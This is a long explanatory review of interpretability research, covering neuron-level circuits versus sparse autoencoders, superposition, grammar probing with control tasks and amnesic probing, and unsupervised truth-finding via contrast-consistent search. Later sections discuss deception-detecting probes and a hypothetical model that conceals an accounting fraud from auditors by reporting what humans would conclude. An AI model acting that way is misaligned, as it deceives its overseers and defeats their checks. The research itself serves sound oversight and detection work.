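Sparse autoencoders were supposed to describe a model's behavior with fewer parts than neurons could. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and kept the top $k$. Then they replaced every other unit's activation with its average and tested the model on 40 new pairs per type. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs:

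$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}{m_{\text{whole model}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}$$

In an invented example, the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit averaged out, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, so faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit, which should destroy the preference.

Neurons looked bad in earlier comparisons partly because the studies used the MLP layer's outputs as the neuron baseline, rather than the neurons' activations. An MLP layer computes these activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Each number in the output mixes many neurons, and no function acts on it separately, so there is little reason to expect it to mean anything by itself. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

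The remaining gap came from the ranking method. Integrated gradients, the 2017 saliency method, is noisy in deep models. The researchers replaced it with RelP, a relative of layerwise relevance propagation that needs one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and neurons were as compact a basis as sparse autoencoders.

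The neurons on a short list may still be uninterpretable, so they also examined how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 influential neurons for this question. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of all but the "state" group changed the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

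That is causal evidence for single neurons. Huang and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and found none. But it is selective, because the 23 neurons are those whose descriptions made sense, and the other 234 also mattered to the answer. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's rereading

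Cammarata goes much further, arguing in his essay that the examples that started the move away from neurons were mistakes, including the car circuit that he and Olah found in 2019. If the network had stored "car" among dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should read it back out, but he now says that none does. The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the team published or that he ever saw, and he knows of no other example from anyone since.

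His main experiment concerns InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which looked like an extreme case of superposition. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that each neuron in a smaller network will respond to more unrelated things.

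The broad car neuron resembles the one that Bricken and colleagues described, which activates for both A and B because it lacks the capacity to distinguish them. People call such a neuron general when A and B are two kinds of car, and polysemantic when they are citations and Korean text. Cammarata claims that the groupings in real networks mostly make sense once someone works out how they arose. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its examples had nothing in common.

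Cammarata's evidence for current language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he treats each sign, or pole, as a separate thing to explain. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The well-known 90% figure is imprecise. In a footnote, Cammarata explains that it varies with how weak an activation one counts and with what one regards as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one thing with fuzzy edges or three things. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He added an overall number because early readers of the essay felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it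 too much.

### Sparse, describable and predictable

A month later, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

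They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Deleting a neuron makes the model worse, and substituting activations predicted from the neuron's description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

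Random text is an easy comparison, though, because even a label as broad as "sport" would distinguish a tennis neuron's passages from random ones quite well. Even 95% accuracy can mean many false alarms if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is active in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages. In 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flags are wrong. The 73% figure is more convincing because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model, but it applies only to strong activations.

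Tigges and colleagues also changed what counts as understanding a neuron. They sort its activity by its effect on the rest of the network and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by those texts, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1% of the time or less.

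"Adds John" is the better description for explaining the model's next word, but a password-cracking alarm based on it would also sound for Bible study. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but steered the model's behavior about as well as trained methods.

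Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, sells interpretability products, and its *intentional design* describes a plan to develop technology for steering how models train. The company gains if customers and investors believe that people can understand networks. That is a reason to be wary of its optimism, but it doesn't explain this particular conclusion, because Goodfire was just as optimistic when it backed the opposite diagnosis. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive discusses breakthroughs in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders. Two of the supporting studies also came from outside Goodfire, one from researchers at Transluce and Stanford and the other from Anthropic's fellowship program.

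### Weak activations and larger models

Two groups of results make a simple revival difficult. The first concerns weak activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect, and that inputs causing weaker activations are often very different. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from strong activations. These findings may both be true despite seeming to contradict each other, because Tigges and colleagues count roughly the top 3% of positive values and the bottom 3% of negative ones as strong. In a million tokens, that is up to 60,000 activations, far more than the 20 or so that people used to look at when they wrote labels. If both findings are true, a description based on the top 20 is inadequate even for a well-behaved neuron.

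inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary (dense) models, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to 20 in Gemma 3.

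Nobody can read 286,000 labels to explain one token, even if every label is perfect. This doesn't refute Cammarata, because how many neurons a model needs is a separate question from whether each one makes sense. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found were for a single choice between two verb forms, whereas this budget covers everything that affects the next token. A budget set as a percentage is also somewhat stricter for larger models, because their loss is already lower.

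The analysis of Goodfire's own model is more awkward for the company. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts the router had chosen, but removed none from the shared expert, which is always active. inneratom-ai calculated that their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. A better ranking of the neurons reduces this to 12%.

The router may also be part of the reason the neurons look selective. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, and if those are already similar, any neuron in it will seem selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token is being routed.

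### Superposition in the residual stream

Superposition could be real without being the right explanation for odd neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress features through superposition in the residual stream, which all the layers share, but not in MLP neurons. Her claim is about well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features.

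One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In a model with 8 billion weights, hundreds of thousands of neurons may share a residual stream of only about 4,000 numbers. Another reason is noise. In the triangle, the network stores three features and immediately recovers them, but a network that computes with overlapping features has to do this again in every layer, and the errors build up. *Circuits in Superposition 2: Now with Less Wrong Math* analyzes many small circuits embedded in one larger network and concludes that the need to suppress noise limits how much the network can compute. Linsefors also doubts that error correction would be worthwhile. Finally, she points to VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting a network's weights into components. It found fewer working components in MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas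 superposition should produce more.

The evidence from toy models that neurons compute in superposition has also weakened. One small model appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which suggested superposition. According to *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the model's advantage came from an accidental mixing of inputs in the training task and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. Elhage and colleagues did get a toy network to compute absolute values in superposition, so such computation is possible in at least some simple cases.

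Many specialists still hold the older view. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson wrote in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that neurons are polysemantic and that models use superposition. They also raise a problem that would remain even if every neuron had a single meaning and a correct label. Components communicate through the crowded residual stream, so two that never work together can still appear strongly connected.

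*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports evidence that doesn't fully support either camp. If networks packed unrelated features together arbitrarily, two networks trained separately should pack them differently. The paper found that polysemantic structure carries over between models with different designs and training, so it is not random. It also found that the structure is stable but not fully intelligible, which is a weaker result than Cammarata claims.

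### Weak tools, unsuitable models or a false hypothesis

A program can stall because its central hypothesis is false, because its tools are too weak to show that the hypothesis is true, or because its researchers are studying the wrong models. In all three cases, the researchers see bad labels that don't improve with more effort. They can distinguish the causes by changing one thing at a time.

Weak tools were part of the problem, since results improved when researchers changed the tools and kept the model fixed. Arora and colleagues eliminated the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders on one model by measuring and ranking activations better. *NeuronScope* described the neurons of three language models more accurately than single-pass methods did, but it treated many of them as polysemantic and described each meaning separately.

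Older networks may have been unsuitable for finding readable neurons. The best evidence is the retrained InceptionV1, because its architecture changed while its size and data stayed the same. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, which is older still, the directions along which activations vary most gave clearer and more complete explanations than the most important neurons. Participants in a user study also found them clearer. Cammarata's InceptionV1 experiment is weaker because "easily interpretable" is his own judgment. Other people can browse the network, but a blinded rating like the one from 2023 would be much better evidence.

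The most quoted comparison is between OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and Cammarata's current estimate that about 90% have one main job. The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the two, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require labeling GPT-2 XL with the new agents and Qwen3-32B with the old method, then having blinded raters score all the results by one standard that includes weak activations. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% claim, which would cover part of this.

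Researchers in 2023 had good reason to try something other than neurons, which were mostly unreadable with the tools and models they had, but less reason to conclude that neurons would stay that way. Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread the circuit in *Zoom In*, and the toy models showed only what was possible. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues reported that small combinations of polysemantic neurons in real language models could pick out concepts cleanly, as superposition predicts. But the same thing could happen in a network that has fewer features than neurons and doesn't line them up with single neurons, and Bricken and colleagues had shown another way for polysemantic neurons to arise. The serious mistake came afterwards, when researchers used the diagnosis as an excuse to stop checking. Later studies of circuits left MLP activations out of their comparisons, so for years nobody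 knew how much sparse autoencoders added. Including them would have taken little extra work, since a model computes its neurons' activations anyway and there is no second network to train.

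## Probing for grammar: does the model use what the probe finds?

Someone training a probe starts with a property, such as the tense of a verb, and looks for any combination of neurons that predicts it. Neuron labeling works in the other direction, from a neuron to a description of it. Between about 2016 and 2021, researchers trained probes for many kinds of grammar and often took high accuracy to mean that a language model had learned the property and relied on it. Experiments from 2018 onwards showed that neither conclusion follows from accuracy alone.

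### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs. We take sentences that linguists have already tagged, run them through the model, and record the activations $h$ for each word at one layer. Then we train a classifier to predict the tag from $h$, leaving the model's own weights fixed. A linear probe computes

$$P(\text{tag} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

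The matrix $A$ has one row per tag, and each row is a direction, so $Ah + b$ gives every tag a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct tags more probable, and we then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training. Some researchers add a hidden layer to the probe. This lets it find more complicated patterns, but it can also compute more of the grammar itself instead of reading it from the model.

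We have good reasons to expect language models to represent grammar. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", which contains the words "the store was out of food". A model will predict the next sentence better if it connects "was" to "chef" rather than "store".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which link each word to the words it depends on. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns link to the verb, so each is at distance 1 from "chase" and they are at distance 2 from each other. The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes squared distances between activations match distances in the tree:

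$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

If $B$ maps "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "chase" to each of the other words and 2 between "dogs" and "cats", as required. Connecting all the words by the shortest possible set of links then recovers the tree.

On English news text, this procedure found 82.5% of the correct links from the activations of BERT's larger version and 77.0% from those of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Linking each word to the next one found 48.9%, and using an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8%, so training had clearly made trees easier to recover. Letting $B$ use more than 64 or 128 dimensions (out of 1,024 in the largest model) brought no improvement, which suggests that the trees occupied relatively few dimensions. But as Stanford NLP acknowledges in its explanation,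 probing answers only the proxy question of whether the model encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract.

The answer also depends on how we train and score the probe. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's formula but trained it to produce correct trees instead of correct distances. On a multilingual version of BERT, their probe found more links than the original in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. But the original scored higher in all nine languages when they measured how well predicted distances correlated with true ones. Each probe did better on the measure closer to its training, so neither score is a neutral measurement of how much grammar BERT contains.

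### Random networks and random tags

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained networks with ones whose weights were still random. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and chose among 45 part-of-speech tags, using data from about 50,000 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*. The columns below show accuracy when the probe had all the labeled training data, a tenth of it, or a hundredth:

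| Prediction based on | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Untrained network | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

With all the labeled data, the untrained network was only three points behind. It had not been trained on any English, but its activations still differed from word to word and contained some information about neighboring words, so a probe with enough examples could memorize which combinations went with which tags. Zhang and Bowman checked this explanation by training probes to name the neighboring words, and the untrained networks did better on that task than any trained one. With little labeled data, memorizing stopped working and the gap grew to 20 points. Zhang and Bowman concluded from this gap that trained models do learn grammar. The 96.7% alone would not have shown how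 much of the accuracy came from training.

Random networks test the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested the probe by training it on nonsense. In their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "ran" always a number. No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

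$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe predicted 97.2% of real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons predicted 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The hidden layer had added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Cutting that layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity. When the task was to find each word's parent in the parse tree, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

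Selectivity can also change how we rank a model's layers. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, and that the probe uses this.

A probe with a selectivity of 4.5 may still owe more than 4.5 points of its accuracy to grammar, because the control task shows only that the probe could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. Control accuracy also reflects more than the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a prompt. This method scored 74.48% on the control task's random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another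 test in the same paper found it the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags.

Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means that a simple probe can recover the property without much memorizing. But high selectivity doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

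### Was the information already in the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let $T$ be a word's tag, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the model's activations for the whole sentence. The mutual information between $T$ and $R$ is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces our uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

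Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before we know the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their proof has two steps. The model computes $R$ from $S$, and no calculation can add information about $T$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If every sentence produces different activations, we could in principle work backwards from $R$ to $S$, so $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. The two are therefore equal, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The assumption that activations differ is mild, since long lists of real numbers almost never coincide.

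The same proof also applies to a network with random weights, or to a sentence written in a reversible code. It also implies that we should always use the most accurate probe, however large, because a weak probe underestimates the information. Pimentel and colleagues objected to selectivity for this reason. A lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, so choosing probes by selectivity favors those that are bad at memorizing, even though people learn words partly by memorizing them.

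They then estimated how much information BERT adds beyond fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. For part-of-speech tags, BERT added information in only five of eleven languages, and the gain never exceeded 9% of the total uncertainty. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, BERT added information in every language, but at most about 12%. Part of speech was evidently a poor test, since most words keep the same part of speech in nearly every context.

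In several languages, including Turkish and Tamil, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText. This is impossible if the theorem's assumptions hold and the probes are perfect, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning from limited data. They acknowledge that probing might instead measure how easily information can be extracted, but they do not try to define ease of extraction.

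Other researchers did:

- *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which appeared a month earlier, measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the cost of describing the probe. A probe that needs a huge lookup table therefore gets a worse score than one that finds a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate.
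- *Pareto Probing* (2020) judges probes on accuracy and complexity together, because either is easy to game alone.
- *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replaces the ideal observer with one who learns from a limited number of examples. Processing can then increase the information available to that observer, much as decoding a message helps someone who can't break the code.

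A fourth proposal, *Conditional probing* (2021), measures what activations add to a baseline $B$, such as the identity of the word. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of probes we allow and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ the uncertainty that remains after using the best of them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Subtracting the baseline's score from the activations' score would be simpler, but it can hide information that only the activations provide. If the baseline reveals a yes-or-no property for half the words and the activations reveal it for the other half, each alone leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so the difference between their scores is zero. Using both leaves no uncertainty, so the activations add 0.5 bits to what the baseline provides.

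The theorem is sound, but it concerns how much information a representation contains, and few people training probes were asking about that. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network could in principle contain as much information as the trained one, but a probe needed far more labeled data to extract it. Ease of extraction matters to the model too, because its later layers have only a limited amount of computation for decoding what they receive. Still, ease depends on which set of probes is considered, and a property that our probe can easily extract may not be one the model uses.

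### Present but unused

Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, and its output is $3h_1 + 0h_2$. If $h_2$ is 1 for past tense and 0 for present, a probe will identify the tense perfectly. But changing $h_2$ can't change the output, so the network doesn't use the information the probe found there.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created much the same situation in networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks on only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs for comparison, then probed both sets for tense.

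| Network | Tense varied in training | Tense always past |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| LSTM, averaged over words | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| The same LSTM, word vectors learned from scratch | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50%. The first two networks started with word vectors trained on other text, which explains much of their accuracy. Even without those vectors, the probes did equally well whether or not tense could have been useful. The sorting by tense agreed with existing labels only about 89% of the time, so a few present-tense sentences probably slipped through.

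An artificial task avoids that problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it far better than chance. It was harder to detect in networks with smaller hidden layers, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

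These were small networks trained for narrow tasks. A language model predicts all kinds of text, so tense is almost certainly useful to it somewhere. To find out whether a particular model relies on a property, we have to remove the property and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

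$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, we get $w \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. Since $w \cdot h' = 0$, a probe along $w$ can't detect the property in $h'$. Another probe might still detect it along a different direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one point. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which outputs a word.

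Any deletion can do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT got about 94% of words right before any deletion:

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
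| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting that information did no harm. Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions. When they supplied the correct tags and retrained the final step, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of the tags was enough to explain the damage. They also report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe finds a property and how much deleting it hurts the model, but with only six properties, this is weak evidence either way.

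"Amnesic Probing" concludes that grammatical relations also matter for predicting words. Its table gives little support for this, because removing the relations meant deleting 738 of 768 dimensions, and deleting as many at random did nearly as much damage.

In this first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output, so the task was mostly copying. The researchers repeated it with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy then started at 57.0%, and fell to 33.3% after part-of-speech information was deleted and to 54.6% after random deletion. It fell most on small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Deleting information about phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends.

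Even a clear null result applies only to the place where the researchers made the deletion. BERT might use phrase boundaries in its middle layers but not at the end, and deletions from the middle layers did hurt predictions of hidden words somewhat. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After deletions from some earlier layers, probes on later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information. Deleting one property may also remove others that correlate with it, so worse predictions don't prove that the model uses the property the researchers meant to delete.

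Some recent studies intervene on a model's activations but measure the effect on the probe rather than on the model's output. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained linear probes to recognize relations between words in three models. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy across layers was 91% for opposites and 72% for synonyms. They then used sparse autoencoders to change the activations, which reliably shifted the probe's predictions in Llama 3.1. Diera and Scherp note that this doesn't show any effect on the words the model outputs. It shows which parts of the activations the probe depends on, but not whether the model uses the information the probe finds, which amnesic probing was designed to test.

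### Probes as detectors

These criticisms matter much less if we only want a detector. Suppose a company wants to flag requests for help with a crime. If the model's activations reliably differ for such requests, a probe can flag them whether or not the difference affects the model's answer. The probe is useful even though the text contains the same information, because the model has already processed the text and a linear probe adds very little computation. This use of probes has outlasted the theory of grammar, and probes later became the baseline that researchers struggled to beat with sparse autoencoders.

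A detector must be accurate on new data, however, and a probe that has learned a shortcut may look accurate until the shortcut stops working. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to check for one. Its probes read an activation from a model's written reasoning and predict whether patching it into another run will succeed. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To check for this, the paper adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea by training control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Shuffling preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between the activations and their labels.

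Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. These probes have therefore learned more than position. But each was trained on a single task and layer, so the margins don't show that any of them would work on another task.

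How researchers split their data determines which shortcuts a test can reveal. Ravichander and colleagues kept the words that carried each property from appearing in both training and test sentences, so their probes could not succeed by remembering particular verbs. A deception probe needs a broader split that leaves whole kinds of deception out of training. If every lie in the training data came from a prompt that told the model to lie, the probe may have learned to recognize the instruction, and it could miss a lie that nobody asked for. People can label which statements are false but not which ones a model believes, so some researchers tried to find truth without labels. Conditional probing can also check whether the activations add anything to a baseline classifier that reads only the text. If they don't, a company could use the text classifier instead.

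A probe direction that detects deception well also may not be useful for controlling it. Expecting deception to stop when that direction is deleted assumes that the model uses the direction, which needs its own experiment. Shone and Dunlap's selected neurons, for example, compared better with trained methods at steering than at detection.

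## Finding beliefs without labels: was it belief that was found?

A probe for truth normally learns from statements that people have labeled true or false. If a model contains information that people lack, the probe may learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true. Alignment researchers therefore wanted to extract this information from the model's activations without using labels. A method that appeared in December 2022 seemed to do this.

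### Why human labels might not be enough

A model that imitates human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. If people train it by rating its answers, it may learn to make errors they can't spot. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" from such a model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence.

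Suppose a model manages a company's accounts, and its activations represent a fraud that the auditors' documents don't show. A direct translator reports the fraud, while a human simulator reports that the accounts are fine. The two give the same answer in every case the auditors can judge correctly, so there is no reason to expect training on the auditors' labels to produce the direct translator.

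### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used logic in place of labels. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features in a model to behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
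2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalize. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe $p$, which gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

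$$L = \underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, and the confidence term penalizes this. Here are four possible pairs of scores for the question about cats:

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
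|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To get an answer, we average $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. The second row gives 0.75, which counts as yes.

The last row gives the wrong answer but has the same loss as the row above it, because the formula doesn't specify which end of the scale is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever reading made it more accurate, so no probe could score below 50%. They suggested a way to identify the true end without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, then "both are true" must be false, so whichever group the probe puts "both are true" in is the false one.

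CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to make them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Within weeks, Huben objected in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* that a four-point gain was too small for a headline result. On GPT-J, the only model in the study built like today's chatbots, CCS reached just 61.7%.

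In a second experiment, closer to the original purpose, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, hoping that the model would go on answering wrongly. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the model retained knowledge its answers didn't reflect, but the added text may simply have confused it. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd answers, and correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test models that were actively lying.

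Emmons speculates that CCS attracted so much attention partly because it came out shortly after the report on eliciting latent knowledge.

### The pairs did most of the work

The original paper also tested two simpler methods on the same pairs. One subtracts each "No" activation from its "Yes" activation and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, which was 70.1% accurate. The other looks for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters, and it was 70.2% accurate. The special loss therefore added about one percentage point. Emmons pointed this out in 2023, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) confirmed it on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Simple clustering did about as well there as the special loss and varied less from run to run.

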